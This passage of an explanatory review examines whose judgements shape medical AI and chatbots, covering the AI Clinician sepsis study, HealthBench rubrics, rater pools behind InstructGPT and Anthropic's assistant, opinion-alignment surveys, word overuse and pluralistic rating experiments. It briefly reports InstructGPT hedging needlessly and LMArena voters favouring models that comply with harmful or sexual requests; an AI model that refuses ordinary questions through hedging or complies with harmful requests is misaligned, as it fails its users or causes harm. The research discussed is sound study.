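On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. The researchers estimated that its policy would save more lives. They also checked it against the records of patients from 128 other American hospitals. Deaths were least common when the doctors' doses had been close to its recommendations.

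Gottesman, Johansson, Komorowski and colleagues (2019) set out the main problems with this kind of research in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. The first is that doctors act on things the database doesn't record. Imagine 100 patients with identical records, of whom 50 look so ill that their doctors give them a strong vasopressor. If 25 of those 50 die, compared with 10 of the others, a system trained on the records may wrongly link the extra deaths to the drug. *Potential source of bias in AI models* notes that MIMIC-IV, for example, doesn't show how much fluid patients received before they reached intensive care. A system could therefore be trained on the record of a patient who seems to have recovered on very little fluid, when she had already received two litres in the emergency department.

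Another problem is that few past patients were treated from beginning to end as the system would have chosen. Suppose that doctors agree with it half the time and that a patient's record has 18 blocks. The chance that they agree in all 18 is 1 in 262,144, so a database of 17,000 patients would probably contain no such patient. Statistical methods can use partial matches, but the estimate then rests on far fewer patients than the size of the database suggests.

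The check on other hospitals addresses the concern that the policy worked only in Boston. It is weaker evidence that the policy saves lives, because the sickest patients tend to receive extreme doses. Almost any moderate recommendation would be far from those doses, so deaths could be least common near the recommended dose even if the recommendation were poor.

Komorowski and colleagues had tried to limit these risks by letting the system choose only treatments that doctors used fairly often, and they called for trials before anyone relied on it. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, including Komorowski, tested the system on four kinds of dangerous decision. It made three of the four kinds less often than doctors did, and retraining it with penalties for unsafe choices made it safer. These results are a good answer to fears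 of reckless dosing, but only a trial with new patients could show a benefit. Tests on new patients are rare even for models that only predict outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of 75 sepsis studies, found only three that had tested a model on patients as they came in.

### The doctors behind HealthBench

Chatbots that answer medical questions don't need hospital records in the same way, since they learn mostly from general text. Doctors can still shape them by deciding what counts as a good answer. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI built it with help from 262 doctors who, between them, had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *HealthBench*).

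For each conversation, doctors wrote a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer should or should not include. Each item carries between −10 and 10 points. Another language model checks which items an answer meets, and the score is

points earned ÷ total of all the positive points.

An invented example shows how a rubric can favour one setting. A mother asks about her three-year-old's fever. The rubric gives 7 points for telling her to see a doctor within a day and 5 for asking about warning signs, and subtracts 6 for suggesting treatment before a test. An answer that does the first two scores 12 out of 12. Another answer asks about warning signs and, after the mother says the nearest laboratory is two days away, advises her to get malaria treatment from the village health worker. It scores 5 − 6 = −1, or about −8%. A doctor who worked in that village might have given points for suggesting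 treatment before a test.

HealthBench has some protection against this. Its doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, so they could account for the patient's circumstances, and one of its seven themes tests whether a model adapts to local diseases and resources. The range of countries also makes it far more varied than a database from one hospital. But 262 doctors across 60 countries is an average of just over four per country, and a doctor who once worked in Kenya and now practises in London may count towards both countries. The number of countries is therefore a poor guide to whose standards dominate. Doctors' idea of a good answer may also differ from a patient's.

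### Tests in poorer countries

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct check, with about 15,000 medical questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. The 30 language models tested did worse on its multiple-choice questions than on similar ones from American licensing exams. Models specialized in medicine did worse than general ones, so more medical training does not necessarily help if the material comes from elsewhere. These models are now old, and current ones would probably score much higher.

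*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had an OpenAI model that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in that group. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together and adapted the tool to the way the clinics worked, so the results support careful local adaptation more than using a model unchanged.

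Kenya is a lower-middle-income country, and evidence from the poorest countries is even scarcer. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of medical AI already in clinical use, most of it for reading scans and other images, and found none from a low-income country. Trials now under way may not fill this gap soon, because 81% of those with a known location are in Western Europe, North America or East Asia (*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

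In Chen's review, AI systems were more accurate than clinicians in the city or country where the systems were developed, at 82.9% against 77.3%. Elsewhere they lost this advantage, scoring 74.1% against the clinicians' 76.3%. In lower-middle-income countries, the AI systems scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant, but only about eight studies came from lower-middle-income countries, too few to show that AI and clinicians were equally accurate there.

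### The case for elite hospitals

Teaching hospitals have advantages as a source of medical AI because their records are detailed and their specialists see many rare and severe cases. A model that copies good doctors could also bring some of their skill to places without them. Even the weaker results in Chen's review suggest that imported AI may roughly match local clinicians, which would be valuable where clinicians are scarce.

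Some models trained at a single teaching hospital also work well elsewhere. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* defends MIMIC as large and diverse, and cites models trained on it that accurately predicted deaths and the need for breathing tubes in other data. *Systematic review of externally validated machine learning models* (Wainstein, Flanagan and colleagues, 2023) describes a kidney-injury model from the University of Chicago, where half the patients were Black. It reached an AUC of 85% and 86% in two other Illinois health systems, where 23% and 7% of patients were Black.

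The Chicago model used 59 variables, while the Kansas model used 1,933. The studies differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that detailed records can be a drawback if a model depends on details that other hospitals record differently or not at all. Wainstein and colleagues recommend simpler models for this reason.

These successes also come from a narrow range of hospitals. Wainstein and colleagues screened 889 studies and found only three that met their standards for outside testing. All three used large referral hospitals in the United States or South Korea, so even the outside testing took place at elite hospitals.

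The argument from expert care is stronger for diagnosis than for treatment, since a tumour on a scan leads to the same diagnosis wherever the patient lives. A specialist's decision to wait and watch may be right in a unit where a nurse checks the patient every hour, but dangerous on a ward with one nurse for forty beds. A model trained only on data from the first kind of ward has no examples from which to learn the difference.

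Developers can also use notes from many ordinary practices at once. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) uses a language model trained on the notes of 26,948 patients from 192 practices in 44 states, whereas the 2020 survey found 34 states missing. Like insurance claims, such notes contain little about people who rarely see a doctor. In this sample, 65% of patients had at least three years of follow-up, and fewer than 4% had visited the practice only once.

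## The paid raters behind language models

Chatbot developers buy many of the human judgements they use from workers they rarely describe. This makes the judgements harder to trace than the hospital records used to train a model, whose source researchers can usually identify. Between 2020 and 2022, several companies published papers on how they collected human feedback. The models in those papers are long out of date, but the papers are still the most detailed public accounts of who the raters were and what their employers told them.

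### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI built InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, by training its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors from the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs, four to nine at a time. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the rankings.

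Applicants first had to pass a test. They flagged sensitive texts and ranked sets of answers, and the researchers checked how often the applicants' choices matched their own. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7. The cut-offs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but they were not strict. Finally, applicants said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech for. OpenAI asked about cultural groups because it could not legally hire people by their demographic background.

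The written instructions told contractors to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. They were to put helpfulness first when rating answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. If the researchers are right, the fault came from their instructions and would have appeared whoever the raters were.

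Contractors, some of them in Bangladesh, judged which answers were better, but OpenAI's customers supplied 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model and all of those used in the final stage of training. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, so people in the company's own networks were overrepresented. More than 96% of the data was in English.

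### What 73% agreement means

The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but this figure can't show whether they disagreed by mistake or because they wanted different things. If every rater picks the better of two answers 84% of the time and makes a random mistake the other 16%, any two raters will agree 73% of the time. They will agree just as often if 84% of raters always prefer one answer and 16% always prefer the other. Repeated ratings could help distinguish the two cases, but to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

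Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of its own raters. They hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. The researchers also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups included in it.

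These results are good evidence that individual raters' quirks mattered little, but weaker evidence about people whom Upwork and Scale AI don't recruit, because the new raters probably resembled the old ones. Almost anyone would prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't, so the comparison with GPT-3 would hide many smaller differences in taste.

### Nineteen answers to a survey

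Only 19 contractors answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. The percentages imply that 18 gave a nationality: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About three-quarters of respondents were under 35, none were 65 or older, and 89% had a degree.

Later writers sometimes take these figures as a description of the whole team. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies develop language models, says 53% of the contractors were in Southeast Asia, but that number is the share of respondents who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The nationalities of the other 22 or so contractors are unknown, so Americans could have made up anywhere from about 8% to about 63% of the team.

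The makeup of a company's rater pool can also change between projects. The 21 raters who answered a similar survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, were more likely to be white and American.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and they did not claim that either group was the right one to align to. They also suggested that when a text affects a minority group, raters from that group might deserve more weight.

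### Anthropic's prolific few

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, recruited very differently. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired workers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. On Mechanical Turk they used only US workers with the site's "Masters" qualification, because they had tried its general and international workers and judged their data considerably worse. They based that judgement on spot checks, not a systematic study, yet it determined which country most of the raters came from.

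The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

The researchers looked at the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not screen workers for agreement. The workers they kept and the Upwork freelancers formed a "select" group of about 30 who regularly received the most important tasks.

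The table compares the two Anthropic groups with the OpenAI contractors who answered the survey.

| | OpenAI (19 people) | Anthropic, general (115) | Anthropic, select (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 65 or older | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |

Tables like this count each person once, but a reward model learns from every choice. If 20 people make 80% of the choices, each of them contributes 4% on average, and one person's fondness for long answers could affect the result. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) similarly reports that about 50 of its roughly 300 American workers wrote some 80% of the messages meant to provoke harmful replies. To know whose judgement a model learned, one would need the number of choices made by each demographic group as well as the number of workers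 in it.

Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may reflect the independence the researchers wanted, but some was error. For example, workers often preferred replies with broken web links. The company also guided their judgement, telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and discussing difficult cases with the select group in a daily online chat.

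### Asking a model survey questions

Descriptions of raters don't show whether the raters influenced what a model says. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, approached the question from the other end, by comparing the opinions of nine models with those of Americans:

1. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organization. The topics ranged from guns to personal relationships.
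2. For each question, they calculated how the answers divided among all respondents and within 60 demographic groups.
3. They put the same question to a model and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.
4. They measured how closely the model's probabilities matched the answers of each group.

The measure takes into account that some answers are closer together than others. If everyone in a group says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is nearer to the group than one that says "not at all". For a question with N possible answers, the formula is

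agreement = 1 − distance / (N − 1),

and the final score is the average over all questions. The distance, known as the 1-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest amount of movement that would turn one set of answers into the other, where moving everyone by one step counts as 1.

Suppose 40% of a group answers "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". If a model always answers "a fair amount", 40% of the group would have to move one step to match the model, 20% one step and 10% two. The distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the agreement is 1 − 0.8/3 = 0.73. A model that always gives the group's most common answer, "a great deal", has a larger distance of 1 and a lower agreement of 0.67, and only a model that divides its answers as the group does can score 1.

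Most of the nine models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, which was not trained on human feedback, with text-davinci-003, which was.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
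| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Agreement with every group in the table was lower for the later model, but it fell least for liberals and people with high incomes. People often summarize this result by saying that human feedback made models more liberal, which omits the fall in agreement with liberals.

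Much of the general fall probably came from the loss of variety in the model's answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one answer a probability of more than 99%, and it expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. No large group of people is that uniform, so even a model that always gave the typical liberal answer would get a low score for matching liberals. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model's answers with each group's most common answers, they were close to those of liberals and moderates.

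The mathematics of RLHF predicts such a loss. Ouyang and colleagues set β, the weight of the penalty for straying from the reference model, at 0.02. At that value, if the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, a 51 to 49 split among raters would become an 88 to 12 split in the trained model's answers.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's, but did not remove any of the gaps between groups. The models' opinions were also inconsistent, with even text-davinci-003 leaning conservative on religion.

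### Did the raters cause the shift?

Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's later models resemble the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and well educated. They warn that their method can't identify the raters, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the workforce behind its commercial models.

The resemblance is also weaker than it first appears. The InstructGPT survey results don't cover income or politics, the two traits in the table above. Only three respondents were known to be American, and a young graduate in Manila may not share a young Bostonian graduate's views on American gun laws. The lack of raters over 65 does fit the finding that models matched older Americans poorly. But all nine models matched them poorly, including those trained without human feedback, so the cause may be the text the models first learned from.

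Screening and instructions could explain the shift at least as well. OpenAI favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers about sensitive speech, and its evaluation guidelines classed language biased against particular groups as harmful. Both could favour answers more common among American liberals, whatever country the contractors came from.

Feedback does not always seem to have this effect. A model from another company, AI21 Labs, still agreed most with moderates and people on low incomes after training on human feedback. So did text-davinci-001, an earlier OpenAI model with such training, though by small margins. The difference between that model and text-davinci-003 could be due to the raters, the instructions, the training method or the underlying model. Public descriptions of these models were so incomplete that OpenAI may not even have made text-davinci-003 from davinci.

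The survey results therefore show that the answers of OpenAI's later models matched some Americans' opinions more closely than others', but they do not show that the raters caused this. Separating the causes requires experiments in which different groups rate the same answers under the same instructions. It is also uncertain how well multiple-choice answers predict what a model says in ordinary conversation.

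### What raters are for

Whether an unrepresentative pool is a fault depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles, in which raters may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence or exercise authority on the public's behalf. He classes the InstructGPT project as extension, because OpenAI selected contractors who agreed with its researchers, and Anthropic's project as evidence, because it relied on its workers' independent judgement.

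Coyne argues that if raters only extend the designers' views, it is no objection that they are unrepresentative, and the company can overrule them whenever it likes. Critics should then direct their complaint at the researchers.

If raters provide evidence, other qualities sometimes matter more than expertise. To learn what a community finds offensive, a company needs either a representative sample of that community or people who know its standards unusually well. Some harms may be visible only to those who suffer them, and to find those harms, including raters from a wide range of backgrounds matters more than representing each group in exact proportion.

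Even a representative sample of raters has authority only if the company agrees to be bound by their decisions and can't remove them for disagreeing with it or with each other. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic met these conditions. Coyne gives "jury learning" as an example of a system that comes closer to giving raters this authority. This 2022 method models each rater separately, so a developer can choose which groups decide and in what proportions.

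He recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question. The table gives his examples.

| Question | Role | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | People who share or can predict the designers' taste |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know its standards |
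| Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Evidence about facts | People with medical knowledge |
| Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | Authority | A random or representative sample of the public |

Projects that mix the roles can defeat their own purpose. OpenAI wanted contractors who could recognize speech that would hurt particular groups, presumably including speech its researchers might miss. But it marked applicants down for disagreeing with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, so an applicant who spotted an insult the researchers had overlooked would have lost points.

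Coyne also warns that companies may use raters to avoid responsibility. A developer could say that independent people had judged its chatbot's answers acceptable, when it had chosen those people for their agreement and written the rules they applied. Treating raters openly as an extension of the company at least makes clear who is accountable, but a few designers then decide how a chatbot treats political and moral questions for all its users.

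### Outsourced workers and hired experts

AI companies now use both outsourcing firms, which employ data labellers in Kenya and elsewhere, and firms such as Mercor and Surge, which supply lawyers, doctors and bankers.

Outsourced labels may not reflect the workers' own values. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a project manager or the client who ordered the data often decides which values take priority. If an American company gives workers in Nairobi a detailed definition of hate speech and rejects labels that depart from it, the labels will mainly reflect the company's definition. The workers still bear the burdens of the job, and long exposure to toxic or disturbing material may harm the mental health of those who label it.

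Hiring experts makes sense when a question has a right answer that most people don't know. But experts also bring tasks from their own profession, especially if the developer asks them to write the prompts. A banker might ask a model to value a company before a takeover, and a lawyer might ask it to draft a landlord's reply to a complaint. The tenant who made the complaint, or a family deciding which debt to pay first, would ask for different help.

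The prompts for InstructGPT came from a narrow group, but most of those people wanted to use the model. When a developer commissions tasks instead, it chooses which occupations to cover, and it has a commercial reason to start with work that businesses will pay to automate. The newer, commissioned data may therefore represent the work of well-paid professionals better than the needs of the people those professionals serve.

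### Where "delve" came from

After ChatGPT appeared, scientific papers began to use "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" far more often. One popular explanation was that the raters spoke varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, in which "delve" is common. If so, the vocabulary of these low-paid and mostly invisible workers would have spread into scientific writing worldwide.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They found 21 that ChatGPT also used more than human authors did. They looked for these words in collections of English from different countries, and the words were not especially common in any variety. This counts against the Nigerian explanation, but not decisively, because most of the collections hold only about a million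 words. A word used five times per million would appear about five times in a collection that size, too few for a reliable comparison.

The same study found signs that later training was involved. The researchers tested how well two versions of Meta's Llama 2 predicted the text of human abstracts and of abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT. The base version predicted the human abstracts slightly better, while the chat version, whose additional training included human feedback, predicted ChatGPT's clearly better. But when the researchers asked people to choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words, the results were inconclusive. By then, readers seemed to have become wary of abstracts that opened with "delve".

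A second experiment gave a clearer result. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first compared Llama 3.2 before and after its later training. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair had the same topic and similar length, but one used many of the words that had increased and the other used few. They left out "delve" and the other 20 notorious words because of the backlash against them.

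The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers technology companies often hire. After they removed participants who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or did too few comparisons, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

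Even a preference that small could have a large effect. If the model starts out equally likely to produce either option, the formula for RLHF turns 52.4% into about 72% when β is 0.1 and into 99% when β is 0.02. Real training is more complicated, and each choice in the experiment was about a whole abstract containing several of the words. But the calculation shows how training could turn a preference that raters would hardly notice in themselves into a strong tendency in a model.

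The experiment had no comparison group from elsewhere, so it does not show that the raters' region matters. Americans might have made the same choices. People anywhere may take formal words as a sign of quality when they have to judge a difficult text quickly. Together, the two studies make human feedback a plausible source of these words, but they give little support to the idea that the words came from African English. If ordinary readers like such words less than paid raters do, the model is fitted to the taste of a hidden group, and the conditions of the job may explain that taste better than the raters' nationality does.

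### What companies publish about raters

In 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published demographics of their raters. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on one of its early chatbot models, acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the raters, and that the raters might not reflect the users.

*Decoding Alignment* reports that OpenAI gave no further information about raters for GPT-4 and later work. Juzek and Ward found that the identity of human evaluators was not public even for models that anyone can download. Outsiders therefore know more about 19 contractors who helped train a model in 2022 than about the raters behind most of the chatbots people use today.

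*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) argues that ChatGPT's users have made the pool of raters much more diverse, because people in 193 countries could give feedback. But the number of countries doesn't show who actually gave it. Even among the paid workers in Anthropic's project, a few people made most of the choices, and feedback from volunteers may be just as uneven. Users' feedback would be a better guide to whom a model serves if companies reported how many people gave it, where they lived and how much it counted in training.

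### Written principles and AI graders

Raters may matter less if a company writes down how its model should behave and has another model check the answers. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, people choose a set of principles and a language model judges which answers follow them best. AI graders are much cheaper than people. Coyne cites early studies in which models trained on AI feedback did about as well as, or better than, models trained on human feedback.

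Another advantage of written principles is that outsiders can read and object to them once they are published, which they can't do with the preferences of 20 anonymous raters. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public chosen to be representative select the principles, which gives them a more direct say than most paid raters have.

OpenAI has taken this approach far in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

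That reasoning also shows why principles can't fully replace raters. A value such as care does not determine whether a chatbot should first comfort a grieving user or give her practical advice. Someone or something has to decide, and fewer detailed rules leave more to decide. InstructGPT's contractors also worked from written principles, with a chat room for questions, and they still disagreed about a quarter of the time.

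An AI grader also has to interpret the principles. According to Coyne, its interpretation draws on the text it learned from, which may reflect moral reasoning, the standards of some community, or both. A grader trained on human feedback may also pass on the preferences of earlier raters. A method called Inverse Constitutional AI makes that link explicit by having a language model extract the principles from choices people have already made.

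An AI grader can also make disagreement harder to see. When two people apply the same rule and reach different conclusions, the company has a record that the rule was unclear. A single grader that always reaches the same conclusion leaves no such record, even if half of the chatbot's users would have decided differently. A company could test for this by having people from different groups review a sample of the grader's decisions, but it would need to recruit raters again and decide whom they should represent.

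## Experiments that compare groups of raters

To test whether the choice of raters changes a model, researchers need different groups to judge the same answers under the same rules. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings this way and then trained separate models on each group's ratings.

### The same answers, rated by 1,095 people

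Between September 2024 and January 2025, Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Just over half lived in the United States and almost all the rest in Germany. Each person read five chatbot answers, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, and judged whether each was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, and biased by gender stereotypes. They answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", giving 27,375 ratings in total.

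Because the draw was random, no group chose its own topics. All the answers were about gender and came from an uncensored model, which was sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. As a result, raters saw many answers they could object to.

People who rated the same answer gave it different ratings about 85% of the time, and some of that disagreement was related to which groups they belonged to. The paper reports that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, not in points on the scale. If half of women agree that an answer is toxic, their odds are 1 to 1 and men's are 0.82 to 1, so about 45% of men agree. The table shows every statistically significant difference in the study converted in this way.

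| Judgement | Group | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Share of the group that agrees if half of the comparison group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men | Women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotyped | Men | Women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Emotionally aware | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotionally aware | Black participants | White participants | 1.44 | 59% |
| Sensitive and open | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
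| Sensitive and open | Black participants | White participants | 1.58 | 61% |
| Helpful | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

These seven results come from 70 tests. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results at the usual 5% threshold, but all seven had p-values of about 0.01 or less, so most are probably real. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five judgements. Politics, ethnicity and age did not significantly affect toxicity ratings.

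People in the same group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and equals 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. For toxicity ratings, every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44.

The focus on gender probably made the differences between men and women larger than they would be for ordinary questions. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which a rater's background mattered most when the text concerned the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ raters judged homophobic comments.

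### Models trained on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

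Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049, or about five more answers in every hundred. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Ali and colleagues found that these effects were consistent across the seven models and that there was no significant spillover, so a model trained on women's ratings of toxicity was not significantly more or less emotionally aware than one trained on men's.

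These shifts are small, but the training sets were also small. The study's 138 Black participants judged five answers each, so the models in that comparison can have learned from only about 690 ratings per group.

Conservative and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than other participants did, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower, probably because lenient ratings leave less to correct in a model. Women judged toxicity more strictly than men, and models trained on their ratings became less toxic.

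The scores themselves are harder to interpret. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time, but the model learned its standard for emotional awareness partly from raters OpenAI has not described. If that standard is close to that of white liberals, GPT-4o-mini will give lower scores to a model that suits Black or conservative users well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model, but researchers can't infer much from it about whose ratings make a better one. To find that out, they would have to ask each group to judge the finished models.

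### Rating scales and majority votes

The same study varied how the researchers processed the ratings. The table compares the effects on the toxicity score.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of a two-point scale | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Direct preference optimization instead of group relative policy optimization | 0.139 |
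| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

Group relative policy optimization is a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to a prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. Choosing this method, or taking a majority vote, would have changed the models more than replacing all the men in the rater pool with women. Engineers usually make these decisions, which a company's published description of its raters does not cover.

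Keeping all ratings has an advantage over a majority vote partly because it provides more data. Each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all gave the models 5,475 ratings to learn from, while a majority vote left 1,761 verdicts, one per answer. Keeping only unanimous verdicts left even fewer, probably about 260. Picking one rater's verdict at random for each answer reduced toxicity by 0.146, almost as much as the 0.158 reduction from the majority vote.

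But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings also leaves one number per answer, and it lowered toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as the 0.242 from keeping every rating. Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either, since a 1 and a 5 become a 3. The benefit seems to come from letting every rating count, including how strongly the rater felt. A majority vote discards the minority's ratings and ignores how strongly all the raters felt.

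The result for rating scales needs similar caution. The researchers made the two-point version by merging points on the original scale and dropping neutral ratings, instead of asking raters a yes-or-no question. Dropping the neutral ratings also left fewer examples.

### Finding out what a set of preferences rewards

Ali and colleagues could hold the answers constant because they ran an experiment. Most preference data come from places where the people, the questions and the answers all differ at once, and often nobody knows what the choices have in common. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, built a method for describing such data without deciding in advance what to look for:

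1. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair of answers, the researchers subtract one list from the other.
2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features. On average it may use only four of them for any one pair, which pushes each feature to stand for something recognizable, such as the use of emojis.
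3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. Another model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions fail.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for its length.

The first three steps, which don't use the raters' choices, show which preferences the data could measure. For example, if both answers in every pair take a secular view, no rater can express a preference for a religious one.

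Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer. The features predicted raters' choices with an AUC of 67%, compared with 77% for a reward model trained on the same data and 50% for guessing. The features therefore capture much, but not all, of what is predictable in the choices. The table gives examples from five of the datasets.

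| Dataset | Who chose | Change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers in Anthropic's early project | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question, +7; going along with a violent or illegal request, −14 |
| LMArena | Visitors to a website | Headings, lists and bold type, +19; refusing a request, −31 |
| Reddit | Users of the discussion site | Anecdotes or encouragement, +10; slang or informal language, +7 |
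| PRISM | Paid participants in many countries | Neutral, formal tone, +9; declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic, −14 |
| Community Alignment | Members of a survey panel in five countries | Practical steps, +17; emphasis on sustainability, −34 |

Raters in different datasets have some opposite preferences. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favour critical answers that stress bad consequences, while Community Alignment raters dislike them. Developers often mix such datasets when they train a model, so the preferences may cancel out or combine in unintended ways.

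The most worrying result comes from LMArena, where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A refusal lowered an answer's chances of winning more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues read the conversations in which this feature was strongest. Typically, one model had refused a harmful or sexual request and the other had complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

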